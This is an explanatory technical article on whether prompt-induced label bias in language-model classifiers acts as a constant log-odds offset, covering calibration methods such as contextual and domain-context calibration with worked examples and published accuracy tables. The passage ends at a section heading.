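# Is prompt-induced bias in language models a constant logit offset, or does it depend on the input?

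## Prompt bias and the constant-offset hypothesis

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text, so it can work as a classifier. For example, a prompt can present a film review and end where the verdict belongs, and the classification is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is the more likely continuation. People use the same method to detect hate speech, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and grade the output of other models.

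Two prompts with the same question can produce different answers, and some prompts push the model towards one answer almost regardless of the item it has to judge. Researchers call this push prompt bias or label bias. In the simplest account, a given prompt adds a fixed amount to the score of one answer for every item, and subtracting that amount removes the bias. In the competing account, the amount varies with the item, so subtracting a fixed amount can't remove the bias for every item. Most of the evidence comes from small open models or from models of 2021 to 2023, so the model's name and date matter for nearly every result.

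### How a prompted model classifies

The *input*, $x$, is the item to be judged, such as a review, a tweet or a statement. The *context*, $C$, is everything else in the prompt: the instructions, the template, and any worked examples and their order. A *label word* is a word that stands for an answer.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example of few-shot classification with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The prompt contains two short reviews, "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", each followed by its correct label, and then a third review with no label. The model learns the task from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context or few-shot learning. The experimenter compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the missing label and chooses the more probable one. People still classify this way.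 In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to grade answers to questions about videos, and took whichever of "Yes" and "No" scored higher as its verdict.

Those scores are *logits*, the raw numbers a model computes for each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. The softmax function converts them by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "positive" has a logit of 9.2 and "negative" has one of 8.0. The sum is the same for both words, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, as Guo and Yuan note in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026). The ratio is therefore $e^{9.2-8.0} = e^{1.2}$, so "positive" is about 3.3 times as probable as "negative". The logarithm of that ratio, the *log-odds*, is the difference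 between the logits, 1.2. "Positive" is more probable than "negative" whenever the log-odds is above zero. If these were the only two possible words, a log-odds of 1.2 would give them probabilities of about 77% and 23%.

A constant bias has to be defined in log-odds, because a fixed shift in log-odds changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Adding 1.2 to the log-odds takes an evenly balanced input from 50% to 77%, but takes an input already at 95% only to about 98%. Somebody who compared probabilities would see the bias shrink near 0% and 100% and might wrongly conclude that it depended on the input.

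### The biases that Zhao and colleagues named

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues traced GPT-3's instability to three biases. *Majority label bias* is a preference for the most frequent label among the worked examples. *Recency bias* is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it could outweigh majority label bias. With one prompt that had mostly positive examples but ended with a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. *Common token bias* is a preference for words that were frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into fourteen equally common topics, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

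In their best-known result, just reordering the four worked examples in the prompt could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on film-review sentiment from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

That result comes from a small, early-generation model, and it measures the gap between a bad order and a good one rather than a typical difference. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of order again with fourteen open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Reordering a fixed set of examples gave a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for swapping in different examples. The two studies are not directly comparable, because a standard deviation is always smaller than the best-to-worst range of the same data, but order clearly still affected accuracy.

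Newer models still show label bias. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-no questions across all the models it covers, though larger and instruction-tuned versions are usually less biased. Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on prompts in which both labels appeared equally often, which ruled out majority label bias. For many pairs of label words, the models still gave the same answer to nearly every query. The order of the examples could also reverse which label a model favoured. One of the models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When labelling items "cat" or "dog", it almost always chose "cat" if the labels in the prompt alternated and "dog" if they were grouped. With eight examples, both arrangements end on "dog", so recency bias alone cannot explain the reversal. The 2021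 list of causes provides useful terms, but it is incomplete.

### Two meanings of calibration

The usual remedy is *calibration*, which here means correcting a model's label scores for bias. Zhao and colleagues had in mind zeroing a weighing scale that shows 200 grams with nothing on it. In statistics, the word has an older meaning, the match between confidence and accuracy. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, defines this as requiring that 80% of all the cases to which a model gives a probability of 0.8 turn out as predicted.

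Neither implies the other. A classifier can favour no label and still be very overconfident, for example by assigning 99% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. Below, "calibration" without an adjective means correcting bias.

### The additive model and its rival

The constant-offset hypothesis fits on one line:

$$s(x,C) = t(x) + b(C)$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds the model produces, $t$ is the part due to the input, and $b$ is the offset the context adds. In a context with $b = 1.5$, a mildly unfavourable review with $t = -0.3$ gets log-odds of 1.2, as in the example above, and the model labels it positive. A warm review with $t = 2.0$ gets 3.5 in the same context. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores puts both reviews on the correct side of zero. In a context with $b = -0.5$, the scores are $-0.8$ and 1.5, each 2.0 lower than before. The hypothesis predicts that any given change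 of context shifts the log-odds of all inputs by the same amount.

The rival account adds a term:

$$s(x,C) = t(x) + b(C) + g(x,C)$$

The new term $g$ is the *prompt-by-input interaction*, the part of a context's effect that differs from input to input. If the change of context had moved one review by 3.2 and the other by 0.8, the average movement would still be 2.0, but 2.0 would be wrong for both. One reason to expect such an interaction is that worked examples bias the model towards a label and also show it what the task is, which may help more with a sarcastic review than with a blunt one.

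Any set of scores fits the longer equation, since $g$ can absorb whatever is left over. The substantive claim is that $g$ is zero, or small enough relative to $t$ to ignore. The split between $t$ and $b$ is also partly a convention, because adding 1 to every $t$ and subtracting 1 from every $b$ leaves every score unchanged. The equation alone therefore does not establish that $t$ is the model's credence, its underlying degree of belief.

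Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, draw nearly the same contrast for the shifts that follow reformatting or typos in a prompt. They tested two corrections on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One subtracts a constant $b$ from each logit, and the other subtracts a quantity $b(x)$ computed from the input.

Early evidence favoured a constant offset. Zhao and colleagues described the combined effect of the three biases they identified as typically "a simple shift in the model's output distribution". For one sentiment prompt, they plotted the scores of 25 test reviews, which clustered towards "positive". Raising the cut-off for "positive" from a probability of 0.50 to 0.68 (from 0 to about 0.75 in log-odds) gave 94% accuracy on the validation set.

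*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 questions in a synthetic reasoning test. Adding a fixed offset to each label's score, fitted without using the correct answers, raised its macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight) from chance to 0.602. So scores can still carry information about individual inputs despite a very large bias. Neither result shows that $g$ is zero, though. A moderate interaction would have produced much the same accuracy if it left most inputs on the correct side of the new cut-off.

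Differences between contexts do not by themselves show an interaction, because the constant-offset hypothesis requires only that $b$ be the same for every answer within a context. Ahmad and colleagues found majority label bias in one direction only. When three of the four worked verdicts were "Yes", their judge accepted 86% of 200 answers, where human annotators accepted 56.5%. When three of the four were "No", it accepted 58%, close to the human rate. (They had one set of examples for each skew, and the "Yes" set also had a different mix of question types.) This asymmetry does not contradict the hypothesis, since $b$ can differ between contexts in any way. Testing whether $b$ is constant within a context would require the log-odds for each answer, which they did not record.

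### Four hypotheses

"Constant" and "depends on the input" are two ends of a range, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating them as the only options. We can distinguish four positions, from the strictest to the loosest.

1. **One offset per context, for any input whatever.** This is $s = t(x) + b(C)$ taken literally. A figure measured on a meaningless string would hold for film reviews and tweets alike.
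2. **One offset per context and dataset.** The offset becomes $b(C,D)$, where $D$ is the collection the input comes from. It may change between reviews and tweets but not between one tweet and the next.
3. **An offset and a slope.** The context stretches or squeezes the scores as well as shifting them: $s = a(C)\,t(x) + b(C)$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, a score of 3 needs a correction of $-2$ and a score of 5 a correction of $-3$. The correction depends on the input, but only through the model's own score.
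4. **Dependence on the input in further ways.** Two inputs with identical scores in the same context may need different corrections.

The first two are separate because of an observation by Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*. When the open model GPT-J was asked to sort text into "hate" and "neutral", it showed no preference on random English words but put 95% on "hate" when given random words from a dataset of tweets. They named this *domain-label bias* and distinguished it from *vanilla-label bias* (a preference for certain label words in themselves) and *context-label bias* (the effect of the examples and template). In the notation used here, the vanilla and context kinds fit inside $b(C)$, since the choice of label words is part of the prompt. The domain kind does not, though one could count the lean towards "hate" as part of $t(x)$, on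 the ground that words from such a dataset really are evidence.

The main calibration methods differ in which hypothesis they rely on. Contextual calibration (Zhao and colleagues) relies on hypothesis 1. It measures the bias by replacing the input with an uninformative string such as "N/A", then applies the same correction to every input. Domain-context calibration (Fei and colleagues) uses random words from the dataset instead, and so relies on hypothesis 2. Batch calibration (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, *Batch Calibration*, 2023) also relies on hypothesis 2. It subtracts the model's average score for each label over a batch of real inputs.

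Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025) adopt hypothesis 3 in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*. Their supervised calibration uses the worked examples already in the prompt to learn a slope and an offset for each label, measured against a reference label. The slope can be negative, which reverses the model's ordering of the inputs. In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) fit a bell-shaped cluster of scores for each label and put the boundary where neighbouring clusters are equally likely. That boundary can be curved, which makes the method more flexible than a slope and an offset, but two inputs with the same label scores still get the same answer.

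Task calibration, introduced in *Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), represents Hypothesis 4. It is designed for problems with two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. The method runs the model on each sentence alone and discounts whatever answer either one produces by itself, so the correction is computed separately for each pair.

The methods that people usually cite against a constant offset mostly still apply one rule per context and dataset. Domain-context and batch calibration often beat the "N/A" probe, but each computes one number per label for a given prompt and dataset and subtracts it for every input, so their success doesn't show that the bias varies with the input. Gundem and colleagues show algebraically that contextual, domain-context and batch calibration all amount to the model's log-odds plus a constant. Differences in accuracy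 among these methods can be evidence against hypothesis 1, or against using "N/A" to measure the bias, without bearing on hypothesis 2. Prototypical calibration likewise draws one boundary per prompt and dataset, and supervised calibration applies one set of slopes and offsets. Task calibration is the exception, but it largely corrects for the influence of half the input rather than the influence of the prompt.

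## What a constant offset implies mathematically

The equation $s(x,C) = t(x) + b(C)$ describes a constant offset but gives no reason to expect one. Bayes' rule gives a reason by splitting a model's error into a part that is the same for every input and a part that can vary. The error is constant exactly when the second part is also the same for every input.

### The offset in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects the probability of a label given a text with the probability of the text given a label. The probability that a film review is positive, given its words, is proportional to how often positive reviewers write those words, multiplied by how common positive reviews are. Dividing this by the matching expression for "negative" and taking logarithms gives

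$$L^*(x) = \log\frac{P^*(+\mid x)}{P^*(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P^*(x\mid +)}{P^*(x\mid -)} + \log\frac{P^*(+)}{P^*(-)}$$

The star marks true frequencies. The first logarithm on the right-hand side measures how strongly the review's words favour "positive", and the second depends only on how common the two labels are.

A language model in a fixed context also defines a joint distribution over reviews and labels, since it can generate a review as well as label one. The same rule therefore applies to its own log-odds:

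$$s(x,C) = \log\frac{P_M(x\mid +,C)}{P_M(x\mid -,C)} + \log\frac{P_M(+\mid C)}{P_M(-\mid C)}$$

$P_M(+\mid C)$ is the model's *label marginal*, the probability it gives "positive" in context $C$, averaged over inputs (strictly, over the reviews it would generate itself). Subtracting the model's log-odds from the true log-odds gives the correction the model needs. Gundem and colleagues, in the March 2026 revision of their paper, write it as a sum of two terms:

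$$L^*(x) - s(x,C) = \underbrace{\log\frac{P^*(x\mid +)\,P_M(x\mid -,C)}{P^*(x\mid -)\,P_M(x\mid +,C)}}_{\text{class-conditional shift}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P^*(+)\,P_M(-\mid C)}{P^*(-)\,P_M(+\mid C)}}_{\text{label-marginal shift}}$$

The label-marginal shift does not contain $x$, so it is a constant offset. The class-conditional shift contains $x$ in every factor.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but in some context the model behaves as if 70% were. The label-marginal shift is then $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, so this error adds 0.85 to the model's log-odds for every review. Now take a sarcastic review whose wording is three times as common among negative reviews as among positive ones, and suppose the model treats the wording as twice as common among positive ones. The class-conditional shift for this review is $\log(\tfrac{1}{3}/2) = -1.79$. The model gives the review log-odds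 of 1.54, but the correct value is $-1.10$. Subtracting the constant 0.85 leaves 0.69, so the model still labels the review positive.

One constant can correct every input only if the class-conditional shift is the same for every $x$. In review classification, this happens when the model weights the words of each review correctly, up to a factor common to all reviews. In the simplest case, the model's distributions of positive and negative reviews are both correct, and only its class proportions are wrong. Statisticians call this *label shift*, and *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) presents it as the main cause of unstable few-shot classification. Gundem and colleagues think real tasks easily violate the condition.

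The usual calibration methods also assume that the true labels are equally common. If 80% of the reviews were positive, the right correction would include an extra $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Leaving this out misplaces the cut-off by the same amount for every review, so it does not create an interaction.

All of this compares the model with the truth. The constant-offset hypothesis compares the model in one context with the same model in another, and there the truth drops out. Write $R_C(x)$ for the ratio $P_M(x\mid +,C)/P_M(x\mid -,C)$. For two contexts $A$ and $B$,

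$$s(x,A) - s(x,B) = \log\frac{R_A(x)}{R_B(x)} + \text{a constant}$$

The prompt-by-input interaction is zero if changing the context multiplies all of these ratios by the same factor. A model that misread sarcasm in the same way under every prompt would meet this condition. Subtracting the offset would remove all of the prompt's bias, but the model would still be wrong about sarcastic reviews. Inaccuracy after calibration therefore does not by itself show that prompt bias varies with the input. Conversely, worked examples that helped only with sarcasm would change $R_C(x)$ by different factors for different inputs, which would be a useful interaction.

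### Dividing by a reference probability

The original papers on contextual and domain-context calibration describe their corrections as divisions of probabilities. Dividing probabilities by fixed values shifts the log-odds by a constant, because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms.

GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, instead of the ideal 50%, when Zhao and colleagues used "N/A" as the input to their two-example prompt. To correct this, they divide each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", then choose the label with the larger result. In practice, they average the divisor over "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. Fei and colleagues use the same rule in domain-context calibration, but average the divisor over 20 random texts.

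Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the model's probabilities for a review, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ the reference probabilities. After the division, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p_+/r_+}{p_-/r_-} = \log\frac{p_+}{p_-} - \log\frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

Rescaling the two results to sum to 1 multiplies both by the same number, which cancels in their ratio. The reference is the same for every review, so the rule subtracts the same amount from every review's log-odds. With a reference of 0.618, that amount is $\log(0.618/0.382) = 0.481$.

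Any fixed reference works this way, although the method of averaging affects the size of the constant. For two reviews with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95, averaging the probabilities gives 0.725, or an offset of 0.97, while averaging the log-odds gives an offset of 1.47. Fei and colleagues average probabilities, while Zhou and colleagues, who introduced batch calibration, average log-probabilities.

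If the model rates one review 0.70 positive and another 0.95, their log-odds are 0.847 and 2.944. Subtracting a constant offset of 0.481 from each and converting back gives probabilities of 0.59 and 0.92.

In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues mention the alternative of subtracting the reference probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two labels, this amounts to moving 0.118 of probability from "positive" to "negative", so the two reviews go from 0.70 to 0.58 and from 0.95 to 0.83. Their log-odds fall by 0.52 and 1.34 respectively, so subtracting a constant from probabilities is not a constant offset in the sense used here. It can also give impossible values, since a review at 0.10 would end up at $-0.018$.

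The two rules still produce identical labels, because both put the cut-off at an original probability of 0.618. The table adds a review at 0.60, just below the cut-off, and a rule that divides by the reference and then doubles the resulting log-odds.

| Original probability of "positive" | Divide by the reference | Subtract 0.118 | Divide, then double the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
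| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

(The general formula in *Calibrate Before Use* also puts the divided values through a softmax, which would turn 0.95 into 0.80. This has no effect on the labels, because Zhao and colleagues simply take the largest divided value.)

### Rotated and shifted boundaries

Zhou and colleagues' account seems at first to contradict this equivalence. They plot one label's score against the other's, so an uncorrected model's decision boundary is the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. They describe contextual calibration as rotating this line around the origin and domain-context calibration as shifting it sideways, which could easily suggest that the two methods correct different kinds of bias.

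Whether the boundary rotates or shifts depends on the scale of the axes. If the axes show probabilities, dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 puts the boundary at $p_+ = 1.618\,p_-$. This line passes through the origin but is steeper or shallower than the diagonal, depending on which probability is on the vertical axis, so the boundary has rotated. If the axes show the logarithms of the same probabilities, the boundary is $\log p_+ = \log p_- + 0.481$. This line is parallel to the diagonal, so the boundary has shifted. Zhou and colleagues derive the rotation from a rule written as a division and the shift from a rule written as a subtraction, even though they remark that dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting in "logits space". On a common scale, both methods rotate the boundary or both shift it, and they differ only in the text they use as a reference.

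Dividing by a reference multiplies the ratio $p_+/p_-$ by a constant, which adds a constant to its logarithm. The resulting rotation is also easy to confuse with a slope correction, which multiplies the logarithm by a constant and so raises the ratio to a power.

### The limits of accuracy as evidence

Most of the evidence for and against calibration methods consists of accuracy figures. With two labels, accuracy depends only on where the cut-off lies. Suppose a rule labels a review positive when $a\,s + c > 0$, where $s$ is the model's log-odds, $a$ is a positive slope and $c$ is an offset. This is the same as $s > -c/a$, so rules with the same ratio $c/a$, such as the three in the table, give the same labels and the same accuracy on any dataset.

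If subtracting a constant raises accuracy, the new cut-off is better than the old one, but the bias could still be either a constant offset or an offset combined with a positive slope. Zhao and colleagues reached 94% accuracy by moving the cut-off to 0.68, a result consistent with both.

A negative slope, by contrast, reverses the model's ordering. Suppose half the reviews are positive and a model scores every negative review above every positive one. Moving the cut-off could then get at most 50% right, by giving every review the same label, whereas reversing the order would get them all right. In an illustration by Gundem and colleagues, moving the cut-off raises a classifier's accuracy from 30% to 50%, and reversing the order as well raises it to 80%. They also fitted a negative slope in practice, $-0.19$ for one pair of neighbouring sentiment grades with Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

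With more than two labels, dividing by the reference probabilities can give a different prediction from subtracting them. Suppose the reference probabilities for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a review gets 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Dividing gives 0.75, 1.33 and 1.50, so the prediction is "negative". Subtracting gives $-0.15$, 0.10 and 0.05, so the prediction is "neutral". Zhao and colleagues report that division did better on classification, while subtraction did better on tasks where the model generates text and the labels are the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Since the two rules always give the same prediction when there are two labels, the advantage in classification must have come from their datasets with three or more.

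Even with extra labels, accuracy can distinguish slopes from constant offsets only if the slopes differ between labels, as they can in supervised calibration. If all the labels share one positive slope, some set of constant offsets will still reproduce every decision.

The corrected probabilities carry more information than the labels. Among reviews that the model originally gave a 0.95 probability of being positive, the three rules in the table predict that 92%, 83% or 99% are positive, which one can check with enough labelled reviews. But this check compares a correction with the truth, so the correction could fail because the model makes the same errors about the reviews in every context. Testing whether the prompt's effect is constant requires comparing contexts directly.

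### Interactions that depend on the scale

A test for a constant offset has to compare log-odds, because the same offset changes probabilities by different amounts. An offset of 0.481 raises the predicted probability for one review from 0.50 to 0.618, but for another only from 0.95 to 0.968. By the usual statistical definition, these unequal changes are an interaction between prompt and input in probabilities, even though there is none in log-odds.

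Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment that tests people after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The share of correct answers drops further in one condition than in the other. This doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition, because the share of correct answers is only an indirect measure of how much information they have retained. Loftus drew four possible rising curves relating the two, all of which fit the same data. Under two of the curves, people forgot faster in that condition. Under the third they forgot equally fast in both, and under the fourth they forgot more slowly in that condition.

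An interaction is *removable* if some increasing transformation of the scale makes it disappear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so two changes that are equal in speed are unequal in travel time. Later authors have mostly repeated the warning that such interactions depend on the scale, instead of disputing it. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of it after 33 years. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, extend it to studies with yes-or-no outcomes, such as those a two-label classifier produces.

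Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the scores, because such a transformation preserves order. This happens when two contexts rank a pair of reviews in opposite orders, or when switching contexts raises one review's score and lowers another's. Loftus calls these *crossover interactions*.

Loftus accepted that the difficulty disappears when researchers know the exact curve, because they can then convert their measurements. For a language model with two labels, the curve from log-odds to probability is known exactly, which makes language models easier to study than human memory in this respect. An apparent interaction that disappears in log-odds was a product of the probability scale. If the interaction remains, the constant-offset hypothesis as defined here is false.

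If a change of context raises the log-odds of some inputs and lowers those of others, the effects of context and input cannot add up on any order-preserving rescaling of the log-odds, even one closer to the model's internal computation. This pattern is called a crossover interaction, and a slope can produce it. Suppose a review with log-odds $t$ in one context has log-odds $2t + 1$ in another. A review at 3 rises to 7, but a review at $-3$ falls to $-5$. The reviews keep their order but move in opposite directions. An offset with a slope is therefore more than a constant offset on a stretched scale, at least when the inputs lie on both sides of $t = -1$, where the two contexts agree.

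With at least three contexts and three inputs there is a stricter test, which Loftus takes from measurement theory, called *double cancellation*. It can expose an interaction even where nothing crosses over. Call the contexts 1, 2 and 3 and the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose that on some scale every score is a context effect plus an input effect. Two observations can then force a third:

- Input $b$ in context 1 scores higher than input $c$ in context 2.
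- Input $a$ in context 2 scores higher than input $b$ in context 3.
- Adding these inequalities and cancelling the effects of $b$ and of context 2, which appear on both sides, shows that input $a$ in context 1 must score higher than input $c$ in context 3.

In Loftus's example, the first comparison is 0.70 against 0.65 and the second is 0.45 against 0.35. Input $a$ in context 1 scores 0.50. The data pass if input $c$ in context 3 scores 0.40 but fail if it scores 0.55, in which case no increasing transformation can make the effects additive. For noisy measurements, *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) provides a statistical test of whether an interaction is removable.

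### What a constant offset predicts

The hypothesis makes several predictions about a fixed set of inputs scored in two or more contexts:

1. The difference in log-odds between any two contexts is the same for every input.
2. The gap in log-odds between any two inputs is the same in every context.
3. The log-odds have the same spread across inputs in every context. Only their average moves.
4. Every context ranks the inputs in the same order.

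The first two are equivalent, and each implies the other two. All four concern differences or order, so none depends on where one puts the zero point of $t(x)$. None requires the correct labels either. A model computes its log-odds from the prompt without random sampling, so running the same prompt again gives the same number apart from small rounding errors. If the difference in log-odds between two contexts varies across inputs by more than these errors, that variation is the interaction between context and input.

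Plotting each input's log-odds in one context against its log-odds in another would separate the four hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, all the points lie on a single line with a slope of 1. Under hypothesis 2, each dataset has its own line with a slope of 1, so film reviews and tweets may lie on parallel lines. Under hypothesis 3, the points lie on a line whose slope can differ from 1. Under hypothesis 4, the points scatter around any line, because inputs with equal log-odds in one context have different log-odds in the other.

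Small variation in the offset across inputs would matter little in practice. If a change of context raised the log-odds by 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across inputs, subtracting 2.0 would mislabel only a few inputs very near the cut-off.

A constant offset preserves the ranking of inputs by log-odds. This prediction is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to overinterpret, because every other strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking too. For example, three reviews might have log-odds of $-1$, 1 and 3 in one context and 0, 0.5 and 7 in another. Their order is the same in both, although the change of context shifts them by 1, $-0.5$ and 4.

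Researchers often summarise a ranking with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUROC is an even weaker test, because it doesn't depend on the order within each class. If every positive review scores above every negative one, the AUROC is 1, and it stays at 1 if a new prompt reorders the positive reviews among themselves.

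*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* bases its case for label shift on AUROC. AUROC on film reviews was high and barely changed with the prompt, and the paper infers that the model's $P_M(x\mid y,C)$ is close to the true $P^*(x\mid y)$. But suppose a model doubled the true log-likelihood ratio of every review. It would have the same AUROC as a model with the correct ratios, yet its class-conditional shift would be as large as the true ratios themselves. A stable AUROC is evidence against prompts badly scrambling the order of positive and negative inputs, but it does not rule out slopes or other distortions that preserve the order. If two inputs from the same dataset swap places in the ranking when the context changes, by more than rounding error could explain, that rules out a constant offset, with or without a positive slope.

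## Experiments with inputs meant to carry no content

To subtract an offset, one first has to measure it, and the score of a real review cannot reveal it. A log-odds of 1.2 could come from a favourable review in a neutral prompt, or from a neutral review in a prompt that adds 1.2. Contextual calibration tries to get around this with a *content-free input*, a string such as "N/A" that should give the model no reason to prefer any label. If $p$ is such a string, the additive model makes its score

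$$s(p,C) = t(p) + b(C)$$

If $t(p)$ is zero, this score is the offset. The method therefore assumes that the prompt adds the same amount to "N/A" as to a real input, and that "N/A" itself favours no label. When a correction fails, either assumption could be wrong.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues divide each label's probability for a real input by its average probability over three strings meant to carry no content ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string). They measure that average with the prompt's instructions, template and worked examples in place. The 61.8% probability that GPT-3 gave "Positive" on "N/A" therefore applies only to that prompt, and the average must be measured again whenever the examples, their order or the template changes. This takes three extra runs of the model per prompt and no labelled data beyond the worked examples.

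They tested the method on GPT-3 at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters and on GPT-2. The tasks were classifying text from six datasets, recalling facts, and extracting details such as an airline's name from a sentence. For each task they drew five random sets of worked examples. The table shows some of their accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across the five sets.

| Task | GPT-3 size | Worked examples | Uncorrected | Corrected |
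|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 175B | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| News topics (AG News) | 175B | 4 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Question types (TREC) | 2.7B | 4 | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.7B | 4 | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 175B | 4 | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 175B | 4 | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |

Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points, which matches the first row. Their full results include a larger gain, from 22.0% to 59.7%, for the 175B model on encyclopedia topics with no worked examples. Gains were small where the model was already accurate, as on film reviews at 175B. They were also small on entailment, even though the model was not accurate on that task.

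On AG News, contextual calibration performed nearly as well as the best set of divisors found by searching with labelled validation data, though it used no such data itself. For this dataset and model, three meaningless strings therefore gave nearly the best constant correction available.

The choice of string still mattered. With one worked example, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% uncorrected and 74.2% after correction with "N/A" alone. Correction with "the" gave 69.1%, and "the man." gave 79.4%. On AG News without examples, accuracy was 48.5% uncorrected and ranged from 57.3% ("abc") to 65.5% (keyboard gibberish) after correction with a single string. Every string tried beat no correction, which supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that many good choices exist. But if all these strings were neutral and the offset were the same for any input, they would all have given the same correction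 and the same accuracy.

On film reviews, averaging "N/A", the mask marker and the empty string gave 79.0% accuracy, while none of the three gave more than 74.5% alone. This suggests that their errors were in different directions and partly cancelled when averaged.

### Random words from the dataset

Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with text that looks more like the real inputs. Their method, domain-context calibration, uses 20 random texts. They built each one by drawing words at random from the pooled unlabelled test texts until it reached the dataset's average text length. The words are in random order and come from all classes, so each text should carry little information about any one label. Fifty unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate.

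Their central result is the domain-label bias of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which leaned 95% towards "hate" on random words from tweets but not at all on random English words. They measure this bias as half the total difference between the two sets of label probabilities:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P_M(y\mid x_{\text{English}}) - P_M(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})\right|$$

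For the hate-speech dataset this comes to about $\frac{1}{2}(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45$. In log-odds, the gap between 0.50 and 0.95 is 2.94, about six times the 0.481 that Zhao and colleagues' prompt added to "N/A". The measure uses probabilities, so it understates the gap for any dataset where the model already favors one label on random English words.

Fei and colleagues computed the measure for 24 datasets. It was largest for detection tasks, such as finding hate speech or irony, and smallest for entailment. It was low for film reviews but much higher for financial statements and lines of poetry. The datasets with the highest values were largely the same across the five models they compared.

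They then tested both corrections on all 24 datasets with GPT-J and on 12 of them with the 175B GPT-3, using eight random worked examples and repeating each test five times. Averaging their published macro-F1 scores for GPT-J by type of task gives:

| Type of task | Datasets | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic | 10 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Entailment | 4 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
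| Detection | 10 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |
| All | 24 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 |

Contextual calibration made detection slightly worse on average, and domain-context calibration improved it by about 12 points. The contrast was sharper on three datasets of tweets, where the task was to find hate, irony or offensive language. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Worked examples | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
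|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 8 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

With no examples, GPT-J fell to about the level of a classifier that gives every tweet the same label, which would score 33 if the two classes were equally common. A likely reason is that the tweets push the model towards "hate" while "N/A" does not. If the model leans even slightly towards "neutral" on "N/A", dividing by those probabilities pushes every tweet further towards "hate". Neither more worked examples nor a larger model fixed the problem. Contextual calibration also did not help the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 in the last row.

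The effect also depended on the label words. When Fei and colleagues relabelled the hate-speech task with "favor" and "against", or with "X" and "Y", random English words and random tweet words gave almost the same correction. The difference seen with the original labels thus comes from an association between the tweets' vocabulary and the word "hate". With arbitrary labels, one constant offset would have fitted both kinds of random text well enough. The original labels still gave the best score after domain-context calibration.

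### The wording, length and source of the probe

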